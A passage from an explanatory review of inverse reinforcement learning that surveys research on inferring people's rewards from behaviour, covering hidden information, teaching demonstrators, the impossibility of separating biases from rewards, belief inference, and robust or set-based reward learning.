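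A demonstrator's uncertainty can help the learner infer her preferences if the learner knows what information she had. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (Laidlaw, 2021) shows that preferences are easier to identify when decisions are more uncertain. For example, a doctor who always knows who is ill will treat exactly those patients, which reveals little about her priorities. If she is unsure and starts treatment whenever the chance of illness exceeds 20%, she must consider a missed case four times as bad as an unnecessary treatment.

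### How much missing information would explain the behaviour?

The blood pressure example comes from *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026). Benac, Hüyük and colleagues reverse the usual inference by assuming that the experts chose nearly optimally and asking how much unrecorded information this would require.

Their method first fits an ordinary maximal causal entropy model to the recorded data. It then freezes that reward and gives each episode, such as one patient's stay in hospital, its own adjustments:

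r(z, x, a) = r_base(x, a) + Σ κ(x, μₖ) · zₖ,ₐ

Here x is the recorded situation and a is the action. The sum runs over K reference points μₖ, κ is a weight that decreases with distance from the reference point, and zₖ,ₐ is the adjustment to the reward for action a near that point. The algorithm looks for adjustments that explain the actions while penalising their total size. This total size, averaged over episodes, measures the missing information.

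In simulated navigation tasks, Benac and colleagues hid facts that determined whether the agent went left or right. The average size of the adjustments was 1.2 when one hidden fact controlled one turn, 1.1 when it controlled two, and 2.7 when two independent facts controlled the two turns. The adjustments were concentrated where the routes split, so they also showed where information was missing from the data.

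They then hid variables in a cancer simulator with 30 monthly decisions about chemotherapy and in records of 1,684 intensive-care stays. In the hospital data, clinicians chose each hour whether to give a drug to raise blood pressure, intravenous fluid, both or neither.

| Data available to the learner | Actions matched, ordinary method | Actions matched, with adjustments | Average size |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
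| Cancer: all but one tissue measure | 93.7% | 97.7% | 0.54 |
| Cancer: two tissue measures and time | 91.7% | 97.2% | 0.91 |
| Cancer: time only | 87.9% | 96.3% | 1.65 |
| Intensive care: all variables | 63.2% | 89.4% | 5.63 |
| Intensive care: time and weak predictors | 55.2% | 90.7% | 13.56 |
| Intensive care: time only | 54.8% | 90.2% | 13.66 |

Removing useful variables increases the measure, while adding weak predictors barely changes it. The improvement in matched actions is not strong evidence that a missing variable explains the doctors' choices, because the method has so many ways to fit each patient's record. With 30 reference points and four actions, it has 120 possible adjustments for each stay, while an average stay contains only about 60 recorded decisions. The penalty does keep most of these adjustments small.

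A size of 5.63 also doesn't mean much by itself, because it depends on the scale of the reward and the assumed noise. It includes any real mistakes and differences of opinion among clinicians, since the method assumes there are almost none. The method identifies the problem but doesn't correct the shared reward, which would still favour B for everyone in the blood pressure example.

A learner can use the method as a warning by hiding a variable known to matter and seeing how much the measure rises. It can also check whether people persistently act differently in similar recorded situations. Independent mistakes at two turns would produce all four combinations of left and right, whereas a single hidden fact might produce only left-left and right-right. If the differences persist, the learner can then ask the experts what they were looking at.

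### People who act in order to teach

*Showing versus Doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments, first presented in 2016, on how people behave when they want someone to learn from them. In one, 58 people crossed a grid with tiles of three colours, and each colour was either safe or lost the player 2 points. Some people just played for points. Others knew that someone would watch them and then play on a different grid, and that they would share in that person's winnings.

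The teachers took detours and went back and forth across safe coloured tiles. They revisited squares 1.38 times on average, compared with 0.10 for the ordinary players, yet earned about as many points. A standard inverse reinforcement learning algorithm inferred the reward more accurately from the teachers than from the ordinary players, although it assumed that the teachers were only playing. However, the researchers prevented it from assigning a positive reward to any coloured tile. Without that restriction, it might have inferred that the teachers enjoyed walking on the safe tiles.

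Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, ask whether it is worse for a learner to mistake a teacher for someone who is simply pursuing the reward, or the reverse. They call a person *literal* if she acts to get the reward and *pedagogic* if she acts to inform a learner that assumes she is literal. A literal learner assumes the person is literal, and a pedagogic learner assumes she is pedagogic.

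In their example, a robot knows that it may use the pavement but not whether it may walk on the grass. If grass is allowed, a literal person walks on the grass half the time and on the pavement half the time, while a pedagogic person always walks on the grass to show that it is allowed. If grass is forbidden, both use the pavement. Suppose the two possibilities are equally likely at first. A literal learner who sees someone on the pavement gives a probability of 1/3 that grass is allowed. A pedagogic learner is certain that grass is forbidden, because a teacher would otherwise have walked on it. The following table gives the average log loss, where lower is better.

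| Person | Learner | Average log loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pedagogic | Pedagogic | 0 |
| Pedagogic | Literal | 0.20 |
| Literal | Literal | 0.48 |
| Literal | Pedagogic | Infinite |

The loss in the last row is infinite because the pedagogic learner sometimes assigns zero probability to the true reward. A literal learner that wrongly assumes a teacher isn't trying to teach is only less certain than it could be.

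Milli and Dragan prove that this order holds, allowing for ties, in any task where the person and the learner share the same payoff. A pedagogic learner responds optimally to a pedagogic person, and a literal learner to a literal person, so each does at least as well with that person as any other learner would. With a literal learner, a pedagogic person does at least as well as a literal one, because teaching improves on ordinary behaviour for that learner's benefit. The shared payoff is therefore never lower when the learner mistakes a teacher for an ordinary actor than when it makes the opposite mistake.

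The proof allows the teacher to be irrational in many ways, but her teaching must help the literal learner. Her teaching might not help if she misjudges how the learner will interpret her, for instance if she walks in circles in front of an algorithm that infers she enjoys it.

Milli and Dragan then tested both learners on Ho and colleagues' data. As the theorem predicts, the literal learner did significantly better with teachers than the pedagogic learner did with ordinary players. Surprisingly, the literal learner also did slightly better than the pedagogic learner when both learned from teachers, though this difference was not statistically significant.

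One reason is that people taught in different ways, or hardly at all. The pedagogic model described only 70% of the would-be teachers better than the literal model did. In simulations with this mix of teachers, the pedagogic learner's accuracy fell to 90%, while the literal learner's hardly changed. The pedagogic learner was still more accurate, so real teachers must also have departed from the model in other ways. A learner that used a mixture of the two models predicted the teachers' actions much better but did not infer the reward more accurately.

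Milli and Dragan use a small example to show that a model can predict behaviour better and still be worse for inference. In the grass example, suppose there are nine demonstrations, three where grass is allowed and six where it is forbidden. One person in the first group and two in the second use the pavement. An accurate model predicts the pavement a third of the time in both groups, so a learner that considers the groups equally likely learns nothing from a pavement walk. A model that wrongly predicts the pavement two-thirds of the time in the second group leads the learner to favour "forbidden" by two to one after a pavement walk, which is correct for two of the three. The wrong model gives the true answers for all nine demonstrations a combined probability of 0.148, compared with 0.125 for the accurate one.

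This happens because the learner's prior is also wrong, since grass is forbidden in two-thirds of the cases, and one error had been offsetting the other, as with the office worker's soup and the weather. With the correct prior, the accurate model gives 0.148 and the other gives 0.128.

A learner that doesn't know whether someone is teaching can start with the literal model and look for signs of teaching, such as repeated detours that don't benefit the demonstrator. It also matters whether the demonstrator knew that anyone would learn from her. If the literal and pedagogic models imply different rewards, another demonstration may show which model fits. Before adopting the pedagogic model, designers should test it on people whose rewards are known, and judge it by how often it recovers those rewards instead of how well it predicts their actions.

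## Can the demonstrator's biases be learned from the same behaviour?

If a person's biases are known, a learner can allow for them when it infers her reward. Nobody has a complete list of human biases, so one alternative is to infer the biases and the reward together from the same behaviour. Shah and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a graduate student who starts a paper a month before the deadline and still misses it. She may have wanted to finish on time and underestimated the work, or wanted to finish even later than she did and overestimated it.

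### Three explanations of one lunch

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, treat behaviour as the result of two unknowns, a reward R and a *planner* p, their term for a behavioural model. Even in the easiest case, where the learner has full knowledge of the environment and the demonstrator's policy π, the only constraint on R and p is that p(R) = π. Every possible reward satisfies this equation with some planner, because one planner returns π whatever the reward is.

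Suppose the office worker takes soup every day, and that she either prefers soup, prefers salad or is indifferent. A planner assigns one of the two lunches to each of these three rewards, so there are 2³ = 8 planners and 24 pairs of planner and reward. For each reward, four of the eight planners choose soup. If the learner starts by treating all 24 pairs as equally likely, a year of soup lunches rules out half of them but leaves each reward exactly as likely as before. The remaining pairs include these:

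| Planner | Reward for soup and salad | What it implies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Takes the better lunch | 1 and 0 | She likes soup and gets it |
| Takes the worse lunch | 0 and 1 | She likes salad and never gets it |
| Takes soup whatever the reward | 0 and 0 | She has a habit and no preference |

Armstrong and Mindermann construct three similar pairs of planner and reward for any policy. The first has a rational planner and a reward of 1 for doing exactly what the policy does. The second has an anti-rational planner and a reward of −1 for the same actions. The third has a constant reward and a planner that follows the policy.

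Noisy choices allow the same explanations. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, a 2026 paper on how people compare options, models the log-odds of choosing one option over another as the difference in reward, times a number for how much attention the person pays, plus a default unrelated to reward. If someone chooses A over B 73% of the time, the log-odds are about 1. A may be better by 1, with attention of 1 and no default. B may instead be better by 1, with the same attention and a default of 2 in favour of A, perhaps because A comes first. Or the person may pay no attention and have a default of 1 in favour of A. The paper proves that any rewards can fit any set of these comparisons, so collecting more of them doesn't help. If we assume there are no defaults, an uneven split shows which option is better, but not by how much, because attention may differ between comparisons.

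When the behavioural model is known, observing someone in more environments can make her reward less ambiguous, but it doesn't help here. The competing pairs predict the same behaviour in every environment and differ only in what would be good for her. Whether a system serves her soup or salad, it may be giving her the worse lunch. Tossing a coin limits the expected loss to half the difference in value between the two lunches, and no other rule has a better worst case. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a general version of this result by Tom Everitt and colleagues.

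### Why simplicity does not settle it

Scientists often face several theories that fit the same data, and they usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this preference doesn't help to separate a demonstrator's biases from its reward. They measure simplicity by *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest program that produces something.

1. Anyone who has a planner and a reward can obtain the policy by applying one to the other, which takes very little extra code. No pair that fits can therefore be much simpler than the policy itself.
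2. A program that already produces the policy needs only a few more lines to produce each of the three artificial pairs, so all three are close to the simplest possible.
3. A pair that people would consider reasonable is much more complex, because it specifies how far each action falls short of what the person wants, as well as what she does.
4. Reversing both the planner and the reward gives a pair of almost the same complexity that predicts the same behaviour and has the opposite reward.

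Steps 1, 2 and 4 are proved for programming languages in which these operations are short. This condition is needed because a contrived language could give the true pair a one-letter name. Step 3 is a conjecture. Armstrong and Mindermann support it with the finding that irrelevant numbers, such as the last digits of people's social security numbers, affect how much they will pay for goods. A reasonable pair would have to specify the size of this effect and why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. They add that judgements of what is rational vary between cultures, and that centuries of work have produced no simple way to derive people's preferences from their behaviour.

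This evidence shows that a reasonable pair is complicated, but human behaviour is complicated too. If a brain computes actions from something like a reward, the shortest program for a person's behaviour may do the same. The reasonable pair would then be about as simple as the artificial ones, and step 3 would be false.

Step 4 would still hold, though, and it alone is enough to stop the learner from inferring the worker's preference. Changing "take the better lunch" to "take the worse lunch" and swapping the two rewards doesn't make a program longer. Suppose each of these two explanations for why she takes soup needs 8 bits to write down, and the explanation that she takes it out of habit needs 6. A standard simplicity prior halves the probability for each extra bit. If these are the only candidates, she prefers soup with probability 1/6, prefers salad with probability 1/6 and has no preference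 with probability 2/3. The average advantage of soup over salad is zero, so the learner has no reason to serve her soup, even though it can predict her lunch with certainty.

### What has to be added

People often agree when they judge one another's goals and mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions beyond simplicity. They call these *normative assumptions*, which can't be learned from observation alone, because they concern what someone values or what counts as reasonable behaviour.

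Asking the worker what she likes doesn't avoid the problem, because her answer is also behaviour. An anti-rational person who preferred salad might say she preferred soup. To learn from the answer, we have to assume that people usually tell the truth about their preferences.

Examining how the demonstrator makes decisions might provide more information than behaviour alone. In one of Armstrong and Mindermann's examples, Alice has a very strong poker hand, but Bob is betting as if his is even stronger. She calls. She may want his money and expect to win because her hand is strong, or she may want to flatter him by letting him win and expect to lose because he seems confident. If we could read her decision procedure, we could see whether it relies on the cards or on Bob's manner. But we would first have to know what each part of the procedure represents, which is difficult to work out in a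 human brain.

Shah and colleagues consider three assumptions that a learner could use.

**The demonstrator plans in the same way in similar tasks.** Under this assumption, a planner that ignores the reward would need a long list of separate choices, which makes it less plausible. But the reward could contain the same list instead, as a bonus for doing exactly what the demonstrator does. The reversed pair also still fits the behaviour, since someone could be anti-rational in every task. The assumption is therefore not enough by itself, and it may be false if people have different habits in different tasks.

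Assuming that the demonstrator is close to optimal rules out the anti-rational planner. It still allows a reward that includes a bonus for doing exactly what she does, which would make all of her mistakes intentional. The learner therefore also has to restrict the reward, and Shah and colleagues let it depend only on the demonstrator's location.

**The learner knows her reward in some tasks.** Suppose an experimenter pays the worker to take soup on one day and salad on another, and she earns the payment both times. This leaves only the two of the eight planners that take the better lunch, and they differ only in what she does when she is indifferent. If she plans the same way when nobody is paying her, her ordinary lunches reveal her preference. But an anti-rational person who hated money would have made the same choices, so this gets round the theorem only because the experimenter has assumed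 that she wanted the money.

### Learning the planner with a neural network

Shah and colleagues tested these assumptions on their simulated gridworld demonstrators. Their planner was a *value iteration network*, a neural network that imitates repeated Bellman updates. Its adjustable weights control how value spreads from one square to the next, so it can learn to reproduce a demonstrator's planning errors.

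When the rewards for 7,000 of the demonstrator's policies were known, the researchers trained the network to predict those policies from the rewards. They then froze the network and adjusted the unknown rewards in another 1,000 gridworlds until it predicted the demonstrator's policies there. When no rewards were known, they first trained the network on simulated optimal agents, then adjusted the network and the rewards together to fit 8,000 policies.

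The table gives the share of the maximum true reward that a system earned with the inferred reward, averaged over the same six kinds of demonstrator as before.

| Learner | Demonstrators without noise | Demonstrators with noise |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Network that assumes optimality | 86.6% | 47.4% |
| Network that assumes Boltzmann noise | 74.6% | 84.8% |
| Learned planner, some rewards known | 86.6% | 92.5% |
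| Learned planner, starting near optimal | 87.0% | 85.8% |
| Learned planner, no such start | 2.6% | 2.6% |
| Exact planner that assumes near-optimality | 95.8% | 48.1% |

Learning the planner did better on average than assuming either fixed model. But choosing between the two fixed models based only on whether the demonstrator was noisy would have scored 86.6% and 84.8%, almost as good as the learned planner that started near optimal. Most of that planner's advantage therefore seems to come from detecting noise. Known rewards helped more, especially with noisy hyperbolic discounters, where they raised the result from about 76% under the Boltzmann assumption to nearly 99%.

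The fifth row shows the impossibility result in practice. The learner without the near-optimal start inferred almost worthless rewards, yet it was the best at predicting what demonstrators would do after the researchers moved the walls. It correctly predicted 72.4% of an optimal demonstrator's actions, compared with 63.6% for the version that started near optimal. It also earned the same 2.6% for all twelve demonstrators, which suggests that its inferred rewards had little to do with their behaviour.

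Shah and colleagues conclude that the benefit of learning biases is much smaller than the loss from replacing an exact planner with a neural network. Their results support this conclusion for demonstrators without noise, where the exact planner was about nine percentage points better than the learned ones. With noise, the exact planner was far worse, but a fairer test would have included an exact planner that allowed for noise. They recommend a compromise between flexible learning and what psychologists already know about human biases.

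### Learning what a person believes

A narrower approach is to assume that people plan well but misunderstand how their actions affect the world. Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, first infer a person's beliefs about the transition probabilities from her behaviour in tasks with known rewards. They then use those beliefs to infer her reward in new tasks.

Suppose a player presses a button marked "left" and her character moves down. If we don't know where she is trying to go, we can't tell whether she wants to move down and understands the button, or wants to move left and misunderstands it. If we know her target is on the left, the misunderstanding is the better explanation.

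One task with a known target isn't enough to identify the demonstrator's beliefs, because her actions would also fit a belief that every button leads straight to that target. Reddy and colleagues therefore use several tasks with different targets. They look for a single set of beliefs under which a maximal causal entropy demonstrator would probably have taken the observed actions in all of them. In some tests they also assume that she expects from each button only outcomes that some button can really produce.

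One test used a seven-by-seven grid and a simulated player who had mixed up the buttons. The inferred beliefs became more accurate as the number of known tasks increased. A mix-up that was the same everywhere was much easier to infer than one that varied from square to square. In another simulation, the player ignored inertia and thought the arrow keys controlled speed directly, when they controlled acceleration. The algorithm correctly recovered those beliefs.

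The researchers then inferred rewards from players with mixed-up buttons. A standard learner that assumed the players' beliefs were correct failed, while one that used the previously inferred beliefs recovered accurate rewards. Inferring beliefs and rewards together did better than chance but much worse than inferring the beliefs first, as we would expect if different combinations of beliefs and rewards can explain the same behaviour.

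Twelve people also played Lunar Lander, with nine possible landing sites as the known tasks. Their actions fit a slower version of the game better than the real one. Reddy and colleagues built an assistant that worked out what each action would have achieved in the slower game, then chose the action that would come closest to that result in the real game. With its help, players landed successfully more often and crashed less. Their average agreement that the game carried out their intended actions rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale.

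This is good evidence that the inferred model was useful, but weaker evidence that it described what the players believed. The assistant reduced the lander's average speed by 30%, which could make the game easier for anyone. Players may also have understood the physics but reacted too slowly to use that knowledge. Reddy and colleagues similarly acknowledge that people may know how the world works but plan with a simplified version because the full one is too demanding. The human study did not test whether the method could infer an unknown reward.

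### When beliefs and rewards are both unknown

Beliefs and rewards are hard to separate because they are multiplied together. In the first example of the office worker's lunches, walking to the café was worth 2 to her. With a discount rate of 0.5, the probability she assigns to finding it open, multiplied by the value of the meal, is 4. She may think the café is open 80% of the time and value the meal at 5, or think it is open 50% of the time and value the meal at 8.

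If the café is really open 80% of the time, the canteen is still the better choice when the meal is worth 5. But if the meal is worth 8, the walk is worth 3.2, more than the canteen's 3, so she should go to the café and is missing out because of a false belief. A learner that assumes her beliefs are correct will always infer a meal worth 5. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on how people travel, warns that when a model leaves out relevant facts about a traveller's situation, the inferred reward can include the effects of her beliefs and constraints. A bet with a known prize if the café is open would help to separate her beliefs from the value she places on the meal, because her willingness to accept it would depend on her beliefs and not on the food.

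Even if we know an agent's rewards and its beliefs about familiar situations are correct, we may not be able to predict its behaviour in a new one. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) studies this problem for AI systems. In its example, a medical AI system chooses between two treatments and knows exactly how well each works for its current patients. At one level of blood pressure, which 40% of patients have, treatment A works for everyone and treatment B works for half.

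Now suppose that another drug brings all patients to that level. The data don't show how the other 60% would respond, so an observer can't tell what the system expects. It could expect A to work for anywhere from 40% to 100% of patients, and B for anywhere from 20% to 80%. The advantage it expects A to have over B could therefore be anywhere from −40 to +80 percentage points, so the observer can't tell which treatment it will choose.

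So far, the observer has known that the system wants the treatment to work. Bellot and colleagues then suppose that the system instead pursues its own measure of health, which is favourable in at least 90% of the cases where the treatment works. The possible advantage of A then runs from −64 to +82 points. If the observer assumes no connection between the system's goal and the recorded outcome, the range is −100 to +100, and the behaviour provides no information about what the system will choose. Observing the system in more environments can narrow the range when its goal is known, but when the goal is unknown, the observer has to assume how it relates to something measurable.

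### Learning from examples with known rewards

A larger record of behaviour can't remove the ambiguity, because the impossibility result holds even for a learner that predicts behaviour perfectly. More data does make people easier to predict, and Banerjee and colleagues note that imitation works well when data are plentiful and new situations resemble old ones. To resolve the ambiguity, though, the learner needs examples with information about the reward.

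*Supervised Reward Inference* uses such examples without modelling the planner. Its training data pair people's behaviour in many tasks with the true rewards of some states in each task. One part of a neural network summarises a few examples of behaviour, and another uses the summary to predict the reward of any state. With enough data and a sufficiently flexible network, the predictions converge on the average reward among people who behave the same way, which is the best prediction under squared error. If 80% of those people prefer soup by 1 and the other 20% prefer salad by 1, the predicted preference for soup is 0.6.

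The demonstrator doesn't have to be trying to earn the reward. A gesture towards the soup is as useful as taking it if the training data show what such gestures usually mean. The method also avoids the approximate planner that limited Shah and colleagues' learners, and it achieved nearly the best possible results on their gridworlds. In simulated robot tasks, it inferred rewards from very poor demonstrations about as accurately as those demonstrations allowed.

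These guarantees require people to behave the same way during training and use. That is easy to arrange in a simulation, where the experimenter writes the rewards and controls the demonstrators. But someone paid to move a block to a marked spot may plan differently when she chooses a mortgage, and nobody can label her mortgage decision with her true reward.

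## How can a reward be inferred when the model is known to be wrong?

For a decision like a mortgage, designers may not know the person's true reward or have a behavioural model they trust. They still have several options, but each needs its own assumption.

| Strategy | What it assumes | What it guarantees | Main cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Return a set of rewards | A limit on how much reward the demonstrator loses | The set contains the true reward | The set may not settle a decision |
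| Plan for a range of environments | The demonstrator's environment is in the range | A limit on the learner's own losses | Excessive caution |
| Bound a conclusion | The noise is close to the assumed noise | A range that contains the right answer | The range may be wide |
| Look for signs of a bad fit | The learner considers few kinds of reward | Nothing | It misses errors that the reward can absorb |
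| Observe more environments | The behavioural model is correct in all of them | The reward, up to a constant | More demonstrations |

### Keeping every reward that fits

A *feasible reward set* contains every reward compatible with the demonstrator's behaviour under some assumption about how she chooses. The original version assumes that she behaves optimally. If the office worker always goes to the canteen, the set contains every reward that ranks the canteen first or joint first. This makes the ambiguity explicit, but the set may leave out her true reward if she isn't optimal.

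Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, replace optimality with a limit on how much reward each demonstrator loses. The designers declare a limit ε_k for demonstrator k, whose policy is π_k. The set then keeps a reward only if, under that reward,

max J(π) − J(π_k) ≤ ε_k for every demonstrator k

where J(π) is the average reward per step, with later steps discounted. Rewards can't be negative and must add up to 1, since otherwise shrinking a reward would satisfy any limit. The reason for the loss doesn't matter. It may come from habit, temptation or a false belief, as long as the total stays within ε_k.

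Each new demonstrator adds a constraint, so the set can only shrink, and if the limits are correct, the true reward always stays in it. The main theorem gives a condition under which the set excludes every seriously wrong reward, even if no demonstrator is close to optimal. Let π∗ be the truly optimal policy, and consider a wrong reward under which π∗ falls more than δ short of the best policy. The theorem requires a demonstrator k and a reference reward, under which π∗ is optimal, that meet two conditions:

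- Under the reference reward, k's loss is at most ε_k and at least ε_k − δ.
- Switching from the reference reward to the wrong one increases the advantage of π∗ over k.

Under the wrong reward, k's loss is the sum of π∗'s loss, which is more than δ; the increase in π∗'s advantage over k, which is positive; and k's loss under the reference reward, which is at least ε_k − δ. The sum exceeds ε_k, so the set excludes the wrong reward. The declared limits must be nearly tight as well as correct, because a demonstrator whose limit is far too high excludes very little.

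Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues tested this on a 20-by-20 grid with 20 portals, where each demonstrator knew how to use only one portal. They measured how far the optimal policy fell short under the inferred reward. As the number of demonstrators rose from 1 to 20, the average shortfall dropped from 0.389 to 0.043. For a maximum entropy method, it barely changed, from 0.564 to 0.550. That method gives high rewards to whatever demonstrators do most often, and nearly all of them walked past any given portal.

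This measure is lenient because a constant reward, which is in every feasible set, would score a perfect 0. To avoid choosing a constant reward, the researchers took the reward in the set that most favoured the demonstrators over a policy known to be bad. They also fine-tuned a small language model on arithmetic tasks, using five demonstrators who each knew one of five tools. The set-based method ranked a correct answer above a nearly correct one 70% of the time, compared with 32% for the entropy method. A constant reward would have scored 50%.

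### A demonstrator who is still learning

Someone new to the office may try the sandwich several times before she discovers the canteen. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) ask what we can infer about her reward if we assume only that she eventually learns. Her regret after T choices is the total reward she has missed by not taking the best action every time. She is a *no-regret* learner if her regret per choice goes to zero as T grows.

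Under this assumption, a system can find her favourite with a simple rule. Each day, it infers that she values only what she had the day before. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and her total regret is at most f(T), the system loses at most 1 + f(T) in total. For f(T) = √T, this is less than 0.07 per lunch over 250 lunches.

No rule can guarantee much more. A person who takes soup every day has no regret whether she values only soup or likes every lunch equally. However long the learner watches, the reward it infers will be wrong by a constant amount in at least one of these cases. If the soup runs out, the learner has no basis for choosing a replacement.

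The result is better if her choices are noisy. Suppose she is Boltzmann-rational with a known β, but acts on estimates of the rewards that gradually become accurate. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that a learner can then infer her whole reward from how often she takes each action, with an average error that goes to zero. Their bound multiplies any error in the observed frequencies by 2/(β · p), where p is the probability of her least likely action. For the worker with lunches worth 3, 2 and 1 and β = 1, this factor is about 22, so an error of one percentage point could make the inferred reward wrong by about 0.2.

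Both results allow any pattern of early mistakes but no lasting bias. A worker who prefers soup but keeps taking the nearer salad on 5% of days never stops accumulating regret, so neither guarantee covers her.

### Planning for a range of environments

Sometimes designers know roughly what they have got wrong. A robot may learn from a driver whose car handles differently, for example. Viano, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Transition Dynamics Mismatch*, study a learner that finds a policy for its own environment by matching how often the demonstrator visited each state in hers. Compared with learning from a demonstrator in its own environment, it loses at most

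γ · R_max · d / (1 − γ)²

where rewards lie between −R_max and R_max, and d is the largest total difference between the two environments' transition probabilities for any action. With γ = 0.95 and R_max = 1, this is 380d. No policy can lose more than 40, so the bound is uninformative once about five percentage points of probability move from one outcome to another.

Skalse and Abate prove that even a tiny error in the transition probabilities can make the inferred reward badly wrong. This is compatible with Viano and colleagues' bound, which concerns the learner's policy. A learner that spends its time in the same states as the demonstrator can do well even if the reward it inferred is wrong.

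A three-state example shows that the loss can grow in proportion to d, although here it stays far below the bound. Suppose a driver on an icy road gets home 90% of the time and ends up in a ditch the other 10%. Every step after that gives a reward of 1 at home or −1 in the ditch. The learner's road is dry, so it could get home every time, but to match her record it deliberately drives into the ditch on 10% of trips. With γ = 0.95, this lowers its discounted return by 3.8, compared with a difference of 38 between the best and worst policies.

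Viano and colleagues avoid this by adding an imaginary opponent:

1. The learner plans with its current reward for a player who controls each move with probability α. Otherwise an opponent takes over and makes the worst possible move.
2. It calculates how often the two together visit each state.
3. It raises the reward of states that the demonstrator visits more often than they do, and lowers the reward of states that she visits less often.
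4. It repeats these steps until the visits match, then keeps the player's policy and discards the opponent.

With α = 0.9, the opponent accounts for all the trips that end in the ditch. The player always heads for home, and the loss disappears.

In general, the proven bound for this algorithm is looser than the one for the standard method, so the theoretical case for it rests on the example. The experiments are more encouraging. In grid environments where up to 20% of the demonstrator's moves did not go as intended, the standard method's performance fell steadily as the two environments diverged, while the robust method stayed close to the ideal. The robust method sometimes did slightly worse than the standard one when the demonstrator's environment had little noise. These comparisons use the best of four values of α, which designers couldn't identify without the true reward. Viano and colleagues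 suggest setting α from a rough estimate of the demonstrator's environment. The steady decline returns if the opponent is too weak, and performance suffers slightly if it is too strong.

### Bounding a conclusion instead of a reward

Economists often infer preferences in order to answer one question, such as what a tax would do. In models like Rust's, they usually assume that people's unobserved passing preferences follow a Gumbel distribution, which makes the choice probabilities Boltzmann-rational. Christensen and Connault (2023), in *Counterfactual Sensitivity and Robustness*, measure how much a conclusion depends on such an assumption. The assumption affects both the preferences economists infer and their predictions of what people with those preferences would do under a new policy.

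Christensen and Connault's method searches every distribution within a chosen divergence of the assumed one and, for each, every set of preferences that would reproduce the observed choices. It then reports the smallest and largest answers to the question. There are infinitely many such distributions, but they show how to turn the search into an optimisation over a finite list of numbers that a computer can solve efficiently.

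Suppose the worker takes soup on 73.1% of days, and we want to predict how often she would take it if the canteen raised her reward for salad by 2. Under the Boltzmann-rational model with β = 1, her reward for soup is currently 1 higher than for salad, so she would take soup on 26.9% of days after the change. The table shows how this prediction changes as we allow other distributions of her passing preferences.

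| Allowed divergence from the assumed distribution | Predicted share of soup |
| --- | --- |
| None | 26.9% |
| 0.01 nats | 20% to 34% |
| No limit | 0% to 73.1% |

The last row uses only the fact that making salad more attractive can't make her take more soup. Any more precise prediction depends on the assumed distribution.

Many sensitivity analyses consider only very small errors, on the grounds that enough data would reveal larger ones. Christensen and Connault argue that this reasoning doesn't apply here, because no amount of choice data can determine the distribution of the passing preferences. But their method keeps the rest of the model fixed, so allowing a wide range of distributions gives no protection if the worker discounts hyperbolically and the model assumes otherwise.

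The same approach can handle ambiguity in the reward itself. Kalouptsidi, Kitamura and colleagues point out in *Counterfactual Analysis for Structural Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* that choice data give a single answer to only a narrow set of questions about new policies. For other questions, they study how much can still be learned from the data.

### Noticing that a feature is missing

A learner can also try to detect that its model has failed. In 2020, Andreea Bobu and colleagues proposed estimating β together with the reward. If the estimated β is low for every reward the learner can represent, the demonstrator may care about something the learner's features leave out.

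Suppose the worker chooses between a cheap lunch and an expensive one, and exactly one of them contains nuts, to which she is allergic. The learner's reward depends only on price. If the nuts are equally likely to be in either lunch, she takes the cheap one half the time, and the fitted β is zero. She seems to choose at random because the learner's reward doesn't account for the nuts.

A fitted β of zero can be a false alarm, because a worker who really does choose at random also has one. Failing to notice that the model is wrong is more dangerous. If the cheap lunch always contains nuts, a worker who avoids nuts always takes the expensive one, and the learner infers with a high β that she likes spending money. A very flexible reward can also hide an error in the model. The learner had the driver's discount rate wrong, yet her behaviour matched its model exactly, and the inferred reward could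 rank her two routes in the wrong order.

Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, consider a related problem, where the learner has the right features but the demonstrator doesn't attend to all of them. They give each feature i its own rationality parameter β_i, so that the probability of a trajectory τ is proportional to

exp( Σ β_i · θ_i · φ_i(τ) )

where φ_i(τ) is the total amount of the feature along the trajectory and θ_i is how much she cares about it. Only the product of β_i and θ_i affects her behaviour. If someone teaching a robot to carry coffee passes a laptop at varying distances, she may not care about the laptop (θ_i = 0), or she may be concentrating on keeping the cup upright (β_i = 0).

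Their robot looks for features that vary a lot between demonstrations and uses a language model to discard those that are probably irrelevant to the task. It then tells the person which feature it is uncertain about and asks for more demonstrations with that feature in mind. When it updates the reward, it assumes she attended mainly to that feature in the new demonstrations. If she still passes the laptop at varying distances, she probably doesn't care about the distance.

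Twelve people tried this with a real robot arm, which they guided by hand. After the robot's explanation, their demonstrations improved the inferred reward by an average of 0.021 on a scale from 0 to 1. Their demonstrations made it worse by an average of 0.018 when they had no guidance and 0.016 when they had only watched the robot's current behaviour. However, only the explanation condition used the assumption about attention. When the researchers applied the assumption in all three conditions, the differences were no longer statistically significant. Without it, the demonstrations that followed an explanation also made the reward worse.

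The explanations changed what people did. Participants mostly reported emphasising the feature that the robot had named, whereas those who had watched the robot often misidentified the problem. But the researchers had told everyone in advance that all four features mattered, and the robot always named the right one. The study shows that people can follow such a request, but it doesn't test whether the method can distinguish a person who doesn't care about a feature from one who isn't paying attention to it.

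### Watching the same person in several environments

If the behavioural model is correct, observing the demonstrator in a second environment can remove nearly all the ambiguity. Under the maximal causal entropy model, any reward that depends only on state and action satisfies

R(s, a) = α · log π(a | s) + V(s) − γ · E[ V(S′) ]

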